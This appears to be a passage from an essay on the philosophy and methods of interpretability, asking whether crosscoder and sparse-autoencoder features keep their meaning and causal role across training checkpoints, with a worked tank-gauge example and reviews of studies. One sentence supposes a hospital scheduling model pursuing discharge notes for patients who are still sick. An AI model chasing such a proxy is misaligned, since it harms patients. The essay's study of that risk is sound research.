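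Egan divides such an explanation into two parts. The first, which she calls the theory proper, describes the function, the steps by which the system computes it, the internal states involved, and what those states correlate with in the normal environment. She thinks this is enough to explain how the animal sees and to predict what the filter would do in any other environment. The statement that a state "represents an edge" belongs to the second part, the gloss, which informally connects the mathematics to the ability the theorist set out to explain.

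Egan illustrates this with a variation on Twin Earth. A visual device called Visua has states that vary with edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate has states that vary with shadows, and it helps its owner see just as well. An externalist would say the two devices represent different things. Egan imagines a publisher who wants one textbook for both planets, so the textbook's author writes that the device represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. The book sells badly because readers on each planet want to know about their own surroundings. For Egan, the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" depends on what readers need explained.

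Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state in a frog's brain stands for flies, for food or for small dark moving things. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, answers that it depends on what we want to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" suits an account of how its visual system works. A state can misrepresent something only relative to such a description, which Egan calls a gloss. She holds that the internal states are real and have effects, and allows that patterns of activity in a neural network's hidden units can be such states. Baker and colleagues similarly think that different research projects may rightly define "representation" more or less strictly.

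On Egan's account, the facts about the tank feature are what it computes from a log entry, what it does to the model's output, and how often a full reading coincides with a full tank. An engineer who wants to know why the model predicts a note about the inlet valve might label the feature "gauge reads full". A manager who wants warnings of an overflow might label it "tank full" and count its activity on the 20 bad entries as errors. The engineer would count no errors, and neither is wrong about the model.

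This suggests an argument for the deflationary view. If the difference between any two candidates for the feature's referent never affects what the model does, nobody needs to know which is right in order to predict or control the model. If the difference does affect what the model does, a complete description of the model's behaviour already includes that effect. Either way, a further fact about reference would not help predict what the model does.

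Critics question the line between theory and gloss. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, points out that if worldly content helps determine which computation a system performs, the computation is partly a gloss too. *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that even the mathematical content fails standard requirements, such as being determinate. These problems are less pressing for a language model than for a brain, because engineers wrote down the operations the model performs. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues that some explanations in neuroscience use content as part of the theory.

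In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a reader of Egan objected that a theorist must interpret the system before deciding which correlations matter. Egan replied that a theorist can use content to describe the ability being explained without using it in the explanation. This seems right, but it means that the gloss guides the research. Someone who had never thought of the feature as about tanks would have no reason to check it against a dipstick.

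### Causes and natural kinds

An obvious reply to the permutation argument is that "London" cannot refer to Everest because our use of the name is not causally connected to Everest in the right way. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". The word "cause" is also part of our language, so the permutation can reinterpret it, and the sentence "London causes people to use the name 'London'" stays true when every referent has changed. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* explains, causality anchored language to reality in Putnam's earlier work, but in this argument it is another relation that has to be interpreted.

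Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, traces the core of the argument back to Newman and rejects Putnam's answer. If reference requires a causal connection, then a word's referent must actually have that connection, and a sentence about causes coming out true under some interpretation is not enough. A sceptic can keep demanding proof that the words of this reply have definite referents, and any proof would use more words that the sceptic could question. Lewis, following Michael Devitt, says that the reply may be correct even if it cannot win the dispute.

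This is a convincing answer to Putnam. A causal chain runs from the tank through the gauge and the staff's notes to the feature, whether or not anyone describes it, and Everest is not part of that chain. But the tank and the gauge both are, so requiring only a causal connection is not enough to determine which of them the feature refers to.

Lewis himself preferred a different constraint. Most of the ways to group things are arbitrary, such as a class made up of a sparrow, a left shoe and some coffee. Others follow real similarities in nature. Lewis proposed that the second sort are more eligible to be referents. Eligibility comes in degrees and depends roughly on how long a definition would have to be if it started from the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge. The silver things are more eligible than the metal things, and the metal things more than the green things.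 The correct interpretation is the one that best balances eligible referents against making what speakers believe come out true. (Bas van Fraassen thinks that no such metaphysics is needed, because the paradox disappears once we consider how people use their language.)

Eligibility helps rule out gerrymandered referents, but it does little to favor rabbits over rabbit stages or attached rabbit parts, which Lewis admits in a footnote seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. It also does little to decide between the gauge's reading and the tank's level, since both are reasonably eligible properties. And it would not prevent hidden drift. Further training does not make the level more eligible, but it can change what the model has learned, and therefore which referent best balances fit with eligibility.

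### Can structure remove the ambiguity?

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) uses experiments to argue that the relations inside a network can determine what its parts represent. The networks classified images of handwritten digits, and each had ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to work out which digit each one represented from the network's weights alone.

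The method measures how similar the incoming weights are for each pair of output neurons. It then tries all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten neurons and keeps the one whose similarities have the smallest squared differences from the average of five reference networks, where each neuron's digit is known. For networks trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, the method identified every neuron correctly. For networks with standard training, it identified 38%, compared with 10% for guessing, although both kinds of network classified digits about equally well. With only two output neurons, the method did no better than chance even on the dropout networks, because swapping the neurons leaves their one similarity unchanged.

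Lässig considers the objection that the matching procedure supplies the meaning from outside, as an image viewer does when it turns a string of bits into a picture, and replies that the procedure discovers structure already in the network. It does, which shows that the neurons are not interchangeable. But the reference networks come with labels. If we permuted the referents in those networks, so that the neuron for threes stood for teaspoons, the method would find the teaspoon neuron in every new dropout network with the same perfect accuracy.

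Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measures ambiguity within a context, which includes the kind of network, the dataset and what is to be decoded. Within that context, the experiment finds counterparts across networks, as Schnaus and colleagues' method did. It does not test whether an output neuron stands for the number three, the shape of a handwritten 3, or the label people gave the image.

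### Drift as a difference in behaviour

A deflationist can restate the worry about hidden drift and keep most of it. The restated worry is that two checkpoints might use a matched feature the same way in every case researchers have examined, including its top examples, but would use it differently in some case nobody has examined.

In the plant, the feature might make both checkpoints answer "yes" to "Is the tank full?" whenever the gauge reads full and the entry mentions nothing unusual. When an entry also reports a jammed float, the feature might still produce a "yes" at the early checkpoint but not at the later one. Saying that the feature "used to mean the reading and now means the level" summarises this pattern. The summary is useful because it also lets us predict answers to new entries, such as one saying that an operator has painted over the dial. On this view, a label is a compact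 prediction about behaviour, and after drift the old label gives poor predictions.

The hospital's scheduling model is dangerous for the same reason as before. A deflationist still asks whether the model would pursue discharge notes for patients who are sick, without asking whether "patient recovered" really refers to recovery or to the discharge note.

The restatement excludes one kind of drift. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, dipstick rewards could give the feature a new function while leaving the model unchanged. The two checkpoints would then behave alike in every possible case, so a deflationist would say that only the feature's history had changed. Excluding this kind of drift doesn't make it harder to predict what the model will do. The restatement also doesn't separate a change of referent from a change of belief, which Quine doubted anyone could do.

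"Every possible case" covers far more than any log contains. Two checkpoints that agree on all 10,000 entries may disagree on the first entry from a plant with a different kind of gauge. A deflationist therefore has as much reason as anyone else to look for such entries and test both checkpoints on them.

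## Do shared activations and top examples fix what a feature applies to?

Testing checkpoints on new entries takes effort, and studies of how features develop usually rely on a feature's activations and top examples, which a crosscoder already supplies. These would be good evidence about a feature's extension if each checkpoint had its own record and the records included separating cases. Ge and colleagues' study of Pythia is a good place to check both conditions because it follows individual features from random starting weights to the end of training.

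### Features over 32 checkpoints

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000, so they cover early training in the most detail. The largest crosscoders had 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one.

They used the length of a feature's direction at a checkpoint to measure how strongly the feature was present there. Most features followed one of two courses. Some were present in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others, called emergent features, began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that respond to a repeated sequence and help the model continue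 it mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Once they appear, most emergent features last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. But around step 1,000, most of their directions turn so sharply that the directions before and after are nearly orthogonal. The crosscoder still gives each feature a single slot and so treats it as the same feature throughout.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that a feature can keep its identity through a complete change of direction. The measurement covers emergent features, which are barely present before step 1,000, and the crosscoder's design gives even an absent feature a short direction vector. In the small model's 768 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so we would expect the early and later directions to be nearly orthogonal if the early one were mostly noise. The sharp turn may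 simply be the feature first forming. The slower rotation after step 1,000 is better evidence, because the feature is clearly present by then and its final direction still noticeably resembles its direction just after the turn.

Features with nearly the same direction can also activate in different contexts. Minder and colleagues looked at pairs of such features, one exclusive to the base version of Gemma 2 2B and the other to the chat version. In 60% of the pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts. Direction is therefore a poor guide to what a feature applies to, and we have to compare activations to judge whether matched features are the same.

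### One ranking for every checkpoint

A crosscoder does not record those activations separately for each checkpoint. As described earlier, its encoder adds up the contributions of all the checkpoints. Call the sum for feature *i* on token *x* *z*ᵢ(*x*). The version that Ge and colleagues used then applies a gate, so that the feature counts as active at checkpoint θ only if

$$z_i(x)\,\|W^{\theta}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|>t_i ,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad z_i(x)>\frac{t_i}{\|W^{\theta}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|},$$

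where *t*ᵢ is a threshold that the crosscoder learns. The length of the direction at a checkpoint sets how high the sum must be, but it cannot change the order of the tokens. Suppose that the threshold is 0.1 and the feature's direction has length 0.5 at one checkpoint and 0.05 at another. The feature is then active on all tokens with a sum above 0.2 at the first checkpoint and on those with a sum above 2 at the second. Both sets come from the top of the same list.

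A crosscoder feature therefore has the same top examples at every checkpoint where it is active on enough tokens to have any. No change inside the model could make the ranking at step 143,000 differ from the ranking at step 5,000. If a feature keeps its top examples throughout training, that follows from the crosscoder's arithmetic and is no evidence that the checkpoints agree.

Suppose each of the 32 checkpoints contributes 0.1 to the tank feature's sum on an entry with a stuck gauge, for a total of 3.2. If the last eight checkpoints stop contributing because they have learned about jammed floats, the sum falls to 2.4. The entry then moves down the list equally for all the checkpoints, including the 24 earlier ones that still contribute.

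### Probing each checkpoint

Ge and colleagues ran one check that uses each checkpoint's activations separately. They used a smaller crosscoder with 6,144 features. For each feature, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) at each checkpoint to predict whether the feature was active from that checkpoint's activations alone. They then compared the probe's error with the length of the feature's direction. The correlation averaged −0.867 across features (standard deviation 0.153), so probes tended to make smaller errors where the direction was longer.

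This is good support for using length as a measure of a feature's presence. It does not test whether the checkpoints agree about what the feature applies to, because every probe learned to reproduce the same pooled list, which came from the shared code. The check shows that a checkpoint contains enough information to predict the list, not that it would have produced the list by itself.

The tank example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the shared code makes the feature active on all 2,000 entries with a full reading, but a late checkpoint's activations carry only the tank's level. This case is extreme, because a real model's activations would carry both the reading and the level. A probe on that checkpoint could still be right on 9,980 of the 10,000 entries. Its error would be small and the feature's direction could be long, which would fit the correlation that Ge and colleagues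 found.

### Matching separate dictionaries

Researchers can avoid pooling altogether by training a separate sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint and matching the features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this for seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They recorded every feature's activations on the same 20,000 tokens, paired the features of neighbouring checkpoints to maximise the total correlation, and kept pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. Each checkpoint has its own ranking, so a match that lasts across checkpoints is not an artefact of pooling.

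About 50 features in each model stayed matched through most of training. At step 1,000, their activity already correlated strongly with their final activity, but their directions were nearly random relative to their final directions. This supports the idea that what activates a feature can settle long before its direction does. However, part of this result comes from the selection, since only features with stable enough activity could stay matched. In the smaller model, these were 51 of the 2,408 features active at the final checkpoint.

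A correlation of 0.5 is also a weak test of whether two features have the same extension. If the tank feature is either on or off, a version that follows the reading and a version that follows the level correlate at 0.994. Even a later version that was active on only 590 of the original 2,000 entries would pass. Because Stecher and colleagues ignored features active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, a feature for stuck gauges, active on 0.2% of the log entries, would not appear in the record.

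Raising the threshold would catch large changes, but no practical threshold would catch a switch from the reading to the level. A researcher with separate records can at least look up the activity on the 20 entries with a stuck gauge, though only if someone has considered that gauges can stick.

### When a false match looks clean

Ge and colleagues conclude that false matches, where a crosscoder puts two different things in one slot, do not occur. Besides the argument about reconstruction noise discussed earlier, they argue that such a mistake would be visible, because the feature would mix unrelated things and nobody could write a consistent label for it. They report that their features have consistent interpretations.

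The argument works for things that occur separately. If one slot covered legal boilerplate at early checkpoints and football at late ones, its top examples would probably include both, and a reader would notice. But the argument fails for things that almost always occur together. If the slot covered the gauge's reading early and the tank's level late, nearly every top example would describe a full gauge on a full tank. The label "tank full" would fit them all, and the feature would look as consistent as any other.

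Experiments on sparse autoencoders suggest that things that occur together are the most likely to be combined in one feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from two known directions and trained an autoencoder with only one feature. When the two directions were active independently, the feature matched the first direction alone. When the second was active only alongside the first, the feature blended them, with about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. The blend reduces reconstruction error, so training favours it. An autoencoder with enough features for both can separate directions that are merely correlated, but autoencoders for language models probably never have enough features. To look for blends in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and continued the training.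 At every size they tested, up to 65,536 features, the existing features' directions shifted along the new ones by more than chance would explain, which suggests that they had been blends.

Crosscoders are also biased towards representing features as shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two open models with different architectures. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, where 1 would mean that only Llama had the feature. In artificial data where they knew which concepts were shared, every type of crosscoder they tried learned the shared concepts before those exclusive to one model. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but usually produced more false alarms too. So when a standard crosscoder classifies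 a feature as shared, that is weaker evidence than when it classifies one as exclusive.

There is some evidence, however, that a crosscoder can register drift. Ge and colleagues found three features that were all active on long passages of repeated text, each during a different period of training. The crosscoder had apparently responded to a gradual change in activity by ending one feature and starting another. But this happened mostly to features that are active very often, where a small change in activity affects many tokens. Larger dictionaries also divided the same concept into more features, so whether a change appears as one feature or three depends partly on the size of the dictionary. A change limited to 20 entries in 10,000 would rarely be enough to produce a new feature.

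In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model from different starting points and found that closely matching features also tend to receive similar labels. This makes crude mismatches unlikely. But it is little help with the tank example, because two features that differ only on stuck gauges would receive the same label.

### How many examples would reveal a stuck gauge

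Even with a separate record for each checkpoint, someone has to come across a separating case. The gauge is faulty in 20 of the 2,000 entries that activate the tank feature, or 1%. If a fraction *p* of a feature's active cases are separating cases, a random sample of *n* misses all of them with probability

$$P(\text{none})=(1-p)^n .$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 20, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so a researcher who reads 20 randomly drawn examples sees only working gauges about four times out of five. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty gauge, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which requires *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or at least 299 examples. If the gauge stuck in only one full reading out of 1,000, the researcher would need 2,995 examples.

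Labelling procedures use far fewer examples. Ge and colleagues had a language model summarise features from their ten strongest examples, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also writes labels from the ten strongest sentences. Ten random examples would include none of the faulty gauges about 90% of the time.

That pipeline then tests its labels, partly on ten random sentences in which the feature is inactive. Suppose the tank feature now follows the level and is no longer active on the 20 faulty entries. The test would draw its ten from 8,020 inactive entries and include a faulty one only about 2.5% of the time, so the label "gauge reads full" would almost always pass.

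Top examples can be worse than a random sample. The calculation assumes that every active entry has the same chance of selection, whereas top examples are by definition the entries that activate the feature most. If a note about a jammed float weakens the feature without silencing it, the 20 faulty entries may rank last among the 2,000, and nobody will see them without reading the whole list. (If the note strengthened the feature, they would be the first ten entries anyone read, so the ranking can also help.)

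The first possibility is realistic, because weak activations often differ in kind from strong ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a feature's strongest examples commonly have a clear focus, while its weaker ones are more mixed. One feature for the space shuttle was also weakly active on the USS Enterprise, an aircraft carrier that shares its name with a shuttle. A label written from the strongest examples alone would leave out the ship.

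Taking examples from the whole range of activation is a partial remedy. The weakest quarter of the tank feature's active entries contains 500 of them. If all 20 faulty entries are in this quarter, they make up 4% of it. Ten random draws from the quarter would then include a faulty entry only about one time in three, but the top examples would never include one.

### Labels that fail beyond their examples

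The tank example is invented, but researchers have found labels of this kind failing in real models. The best-known early example is from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set looked like good evidence for a different label. Across four datasets, the neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

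Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of the 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region, and the theme changes with the dataset.

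Sparse autoencoders came later, partly as a remedy for neurons that respond to several things, so these figures do not apply to their features. But a feature's top examples still depend on the dataset, because they show what it responds to most within one body of text. If that text comes from a plant with perfect gauges, none of the examples will include a case where a gauge reading differs from the true value. Ge and colleagues trained a second crosscoder on text from educational web pages and saw nearly the same development over training. However, they compared the overall pattern in the lengths of directions, so their result does not show whether individual features would get the same labels from both bodies of text.

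*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested the labels of sparse-autoencoder features. Serbian is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one into the other without loss, so a sentence's script can change while its words and meaning stay the same. Karne selected features in Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose public labels described a topic. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the Serbian version. The table shows how often the feature was inactive on the Serbian version, at the earliest and latest of the four layers tested.

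| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53 the features missed Serbian 30.1% of the time, averaged over the two scripts, which is about four times as often as they missed reworded English. They missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, although the two versions differ only in their letters. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian but not in Cyrillic. A manual check found that the labels of such features were largely accurate on their own top examples, so nobody could have predicted the failures from those examples. Karne chose the features for their activity on the English and Russian versions, which makes the contrast between languages look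 somewhat larger than it is but does not affect the comparison between the scripts.

These figures show that the labels predict activity badly, but they don't establish what the features apply to. The "Olympic athletes" feature may stand for Olympic athletes and miss some of them, just as a dog feature can miss a dog in fog. Or it may stand for something narrower, such as Olympic athletes in familiar kinds of text, in which case its inactivity in other text is not an error. The same activations fit both descriptions, and a longer list of examples would not show which is correct.

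### Silence without a change of meaning

A feature may also be inactive because of the dictionary it belongs to. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word. Instead, a feature for the word "short" supplied the information about its first letter. That feature's direction included a small component for beginning with S, and the feature was active strongly enough to make up for the component's small size. When Chanin and colleagues removed the component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

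They call this feature absorption, and it results from the penalty on activity. Let *u* be the direction for beginning with S and *v* the direction for whatever else is special about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then *u* + *v*. Two separate features, each with activation 1, reconstruct it at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along *u* + *v* reconstructs it equally well with activation √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Combining the directions lowers the penalty in this way whenever one thing occurs only where another does, as "short" occurs only where there is a word beginning with S. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Crosscoders also penalise activity, so they should show it too.

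The tank log has this structure, because the gauge is wrong only when it reads full. Suppose a researcher trains a separate, large dictionary on the later checkpoint, and it includes a feature for stuck gauges. The sparsest solution is for this feature to absorb the full reading and for the "tank full" feature to stay silent on the 20 faulty entries. The "tank full" feature would then be active on exactly the entries in which the tank is full, just as it would be if it had changed from tracking the reading to tracking the level. But the model would still represent the full reading on the 20 faulty entries, as part of the stuck-gauge feature's direction. To find this out, the researcher would have to remove that component from the stuck-gauge feature and see whether the model's answers about the gauge change.

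## Does a matched feature keep its effects on the rest of the model?

A feature's functional role includes both what makes it active and what it does in the model. Activations and top examples show only what makes it active. Researchers can test what it does by removing part of it and watching how the model's answers change. A crosscoder records only activity, so they must intervene on each checkpoint separately to learn whether a matched feature has kept its role. Bayazit and colleagues did this for three open models, using a grammar test.

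### Effects on subject–verb agreement

The models were the one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, the last of which is multilingual. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer, two or three checkpoints at a time. They then gave each checkpoint the beginning of a sentence, such as "The octopi", and compared the probabilities of a correct next token ("have") and a wrong one ("has"):

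$$m(x)=\log\frac{P(\text{wrong token after }x)}{P(\text{correct token after }x)}.$$

A feature's indirect effect (IE) is the change in *m* when its activation is set to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i=m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x).$$

If removing a feature changes the probabilities of "have" and "has" from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4 each, *m* rises from −1.10 to 0. The indirect effect is 1.10, and the positive sign means that the feature was helping. To compare checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues define the relative indirect effect (RelIE), which is each checkpoint's share of the total:

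$$\mathrm{RelIE}^{c}_i=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}^{c}_i|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}^{c'}_i|}.$$

It has the same form as the relative decoder norm, with effects in place of lengths.

Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training and then stayed level up to 286 billion, but the features behind it kept changing. Many of the hundred features with the largest effects mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered at only one of those checkpoints. Early features tended to detect particular word endings, such as "-ans", while later ones responded to whole classes, such as prepositions or plural nouns for people. In BLOOM, detectors that covered several languages replaced detectors for a single language. Two checkpoints can evidently do a task equally well with partly different features, so steady accuracy is poor evidence that any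 one feature has kept its role.

### The feature for "man"

Feature 3852 in the three-checkpoint Pythia crosscoder is active on "man", usually as a singular noun but sometimes inside a word like "manned". Its RelIE shares are 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion. Its effect on agreement was about fifty times larger at the first checkpoint than at the second, and it had returned by the third. Few features matter at the first and last checkpoints but not at the middle one, and most of those respond to punctuation, newlines or random tokens.

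It looks as if the feature lost its role and regained it. But it may instead have been almost absent at 4 billion tokens. Setting the activation *f*ᵢ to zero subtracts *f*ᵢ times the feature's direction from the reconstruction, so for small changes

$$\mathrm{IE}^{c}_i\approx-f_i\,\|W^{c}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|\,(u^{c}_i\cdot g^{c}),$$

where *u* is the feature's direction scaled to length 1 and *g* is the gradient of *m*, which measures how strongly the later layers respond to a small change in the activations. The crosscoder computes one activation for all the checkpoints, so *f*ᵢ is the same at each of them. A fifty-fold drop must come from the length of the direction, from the response of the later layers, or from both. If the direction was a fiftieth as long, the feature was nearly absent. If the length stayed the same, the later layers had stopped using the feature for agreement, and its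 role really had changed.

The decoder norm at 4 billion tokens would distinguish between these explanations, but Bayazit and colleagues report only the effect shares for individual features. Their other results suggest that absence is at least part of the answer. For each type of sentence, they removed the ten most important features one at a time and compared the ratio of the effects at two checkpoints with the relative decoder norm. Between 1 and 4 billion tokens, the rank correlation averaged 0.87, so the features that lost their effect usually had smaller decoder norms too. In a separate crosscoder for just these two checkpoints, the feature for words beginning with "man" has a share of only 0.10 at 4 billion tokens, which confirms the dip but not its cause. The feature for singular "woman" also dips, with shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. Without the decoder norms, feature 3852 does not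 count as an example of a feature that changed its role.

### What RelIE leaves out

Because RelIE uses absolute values, it ignores the direction of an effect. If a feature's indirect effect changes from 0.4 at one checkpoint to −0.4 at another, the feature has gone from helping the model to hindering it. It still gets a share of 0.5 at each checkpoint, the same as a feature whose effect did not change.

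The shares also depend on the task. BLOOM's feature 5819, which is active at the start of a new clause, appears in the results for three sets of sentences, all of which test agreement using the same model and crosscoder.

| Test sentences | 6 billion tokens | 55 billion | 341 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French, from one benchmark | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| English, from another benchmark | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
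| French, from that second benchmark | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Bayazit and colleagues accordingly classify the feature as shared by all three checkpoints on the first set of test sentences, by the first two on the second set, and by the first and last on the third. A change in RelIE therefore reflects a change in one part of a feature's role, and RelIE might change differently, or not at all, on other test sentences.

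Removing thousands of features one by one would take too long, so the shares come from an estimate called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten steps between the feature's actual activation and zero. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a causal relationship. But when they removed highly rated features, the ratios of the effects had a rank correlation with RelIE of about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. The estimate therefore works well for the features it rates as important. They did not test features with low ratings, so we don't know how often the estimate wrongly rates a feature as unimportant.

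### Describing inputs and driving outputs

A label that correctly describes what activates a feature can still be a bad guide to what the feature does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly push the model towards certain words. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction favours most when the model's output matrix is applied to it directly. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much probability the list's highest-ranked token gains when they strongly amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,".

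Among 6,800 features from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, and features in the last third tended to have the reverse. A feature in layer 8 that is active on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 whose list consists of forms of "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "hair" feature by the right amount, the model wrote fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess. Amplifying the "primary" feature did little until they amplified it very strongly, and then the model wrote "school" over and over.

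The second result suggests that the output score is too narrow a measure of a feature's role. "School" is what one would expect after "primary", so the feature has an intelligible effect, but the score doesn't count it because "school" is not one of the feature's own words. It is therefore more accurate to describe an input feature as having effects that differ from its label than as having no effects.

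Most crosscoder studies use a middle layer, where both scores tend to be low, so the words that activate a feature and the words it favours reveal little about what it does there. Even the feature for "man" has no single description. In a crosscoder for Pythia's checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, Bayazit and colleagues found a feature that detects singular "man" and promotes prepositions. In the crosscoder for 1 and 4 billion tokens, the corresponding feature promotes the rest of a longer word, as in "manhood", "manned" and "Manhattan". Both crosscoders include the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens, so the two features may be different parts of what that checkpoint does with "man". Someone who matched them by their top examples could mistake the difference for a change of role during training.

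### One feature, many effects

Even at a single checkpoint, a feature may have different effects in different contexts, so there may be no single effect to keep. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using sparse autoencoders with about 65,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active and reconstructed the layer's activation twice, once with all the active features and once without that feature. They ran the rest of the model on both versions and subtracted the resulting logits. Because both versions are reconstructions, the autoencoder's error does not count as an effect of the feature.

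In every context, the removal shifts the layer's activation along the same direction. The later layers then process this shift together with everything else in the context, so the changes in the logits can point in different directions. If Δ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the change in context *i*, the average agreement over *n* contexts is

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos\big(\Delta^{(i)},\Delta^{(k)}\big).$$

*C* is 1 if the feature always changes the logits in the same direction and near 0 if the changes are unrelated. Hoang and colleagues also tested for looser patterns, such as effects that vary but stay within a few dimensions.

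They compared two groups of features. Value-like features go with a fixed piece of knowledge, such as which country a city is in. The researchers selected these by looking for features whose replacement would make the model place Paris in Japan without disturbing other facts about Paris. Pointer-like features go with an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that followed it. The researchers selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples in such a task. One of the four tasks, translation, mixes the two kinds. The table adds up the results for three types of autoencoder and leaves out features with too few usable contexts.

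| Pattern of effects | Value-like features | Pointer-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 25 | 3 |
| Within a few dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Other regular pattern | 26 | 0 |
| Diffuse, or no pattern that passed the tests | 8,549 | 233 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

A single shared direction was rare in both groups. The second row contains 19% of the value-like features but only about 1% of the pointer-like ones. The last row includes 159 pointer-like features that the tests did not classify, which is not evidence that their effects are diffuse. The results come from one layer of one small model.

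Still, Hoang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the pointer-like group. A feature that helps the model copy has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so its effects differ even though it performs the same operation. These features also affect performance. Removing nine of them together cut one autoencoder's accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

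Comparisons of a matched feature's effects at two checkpoints should therefore use the same contexts for both. Otherwise, ordinary variation between contexts could be mistaken for a change during training. How one describes the role also matters, because the copying feature has a single stable role if that role is to copy, but hundreds if each word it favours counts as a separate role.

### When a role only seems to disappear

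The two faults that Minder and colleagues found in crosscoders can also make a feature seem to lose its role. If the sparsity penalty has shrunk a feature's direction to zero at some checkpoint, setting its activation to zero there has no measured effect, however much the model relies on the information. If the crosscoder reconstructs the information from other features, the information's effect is attributed to those features instead. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with this sparsity penalty, so either fault could have lowered the share of the "man" feature at 4 billion tokens.

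Minder and colleagues devised a test for these faults called latent scaling. It takes the direction *d* that a feature has in the chat model, together with the feature's activations *f*(*x*), and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations *h*(*x*):

$$\beta=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\|\beta f(x)\,d-h(x)\|^2=\frac{\sum_x f(x)\,d\cdot h(x)}{\|d\|^2\sum_x f(x)^2}.$$

They repeat the fit on the chat model's activations and divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is exclusive to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. For example, if β is 0.9 in the chat model and 0.6 in the base model, the ratio is 0.67, so the base model contains much of the feature even if the crosscoder gives the feature a direction of length zero in the base model.

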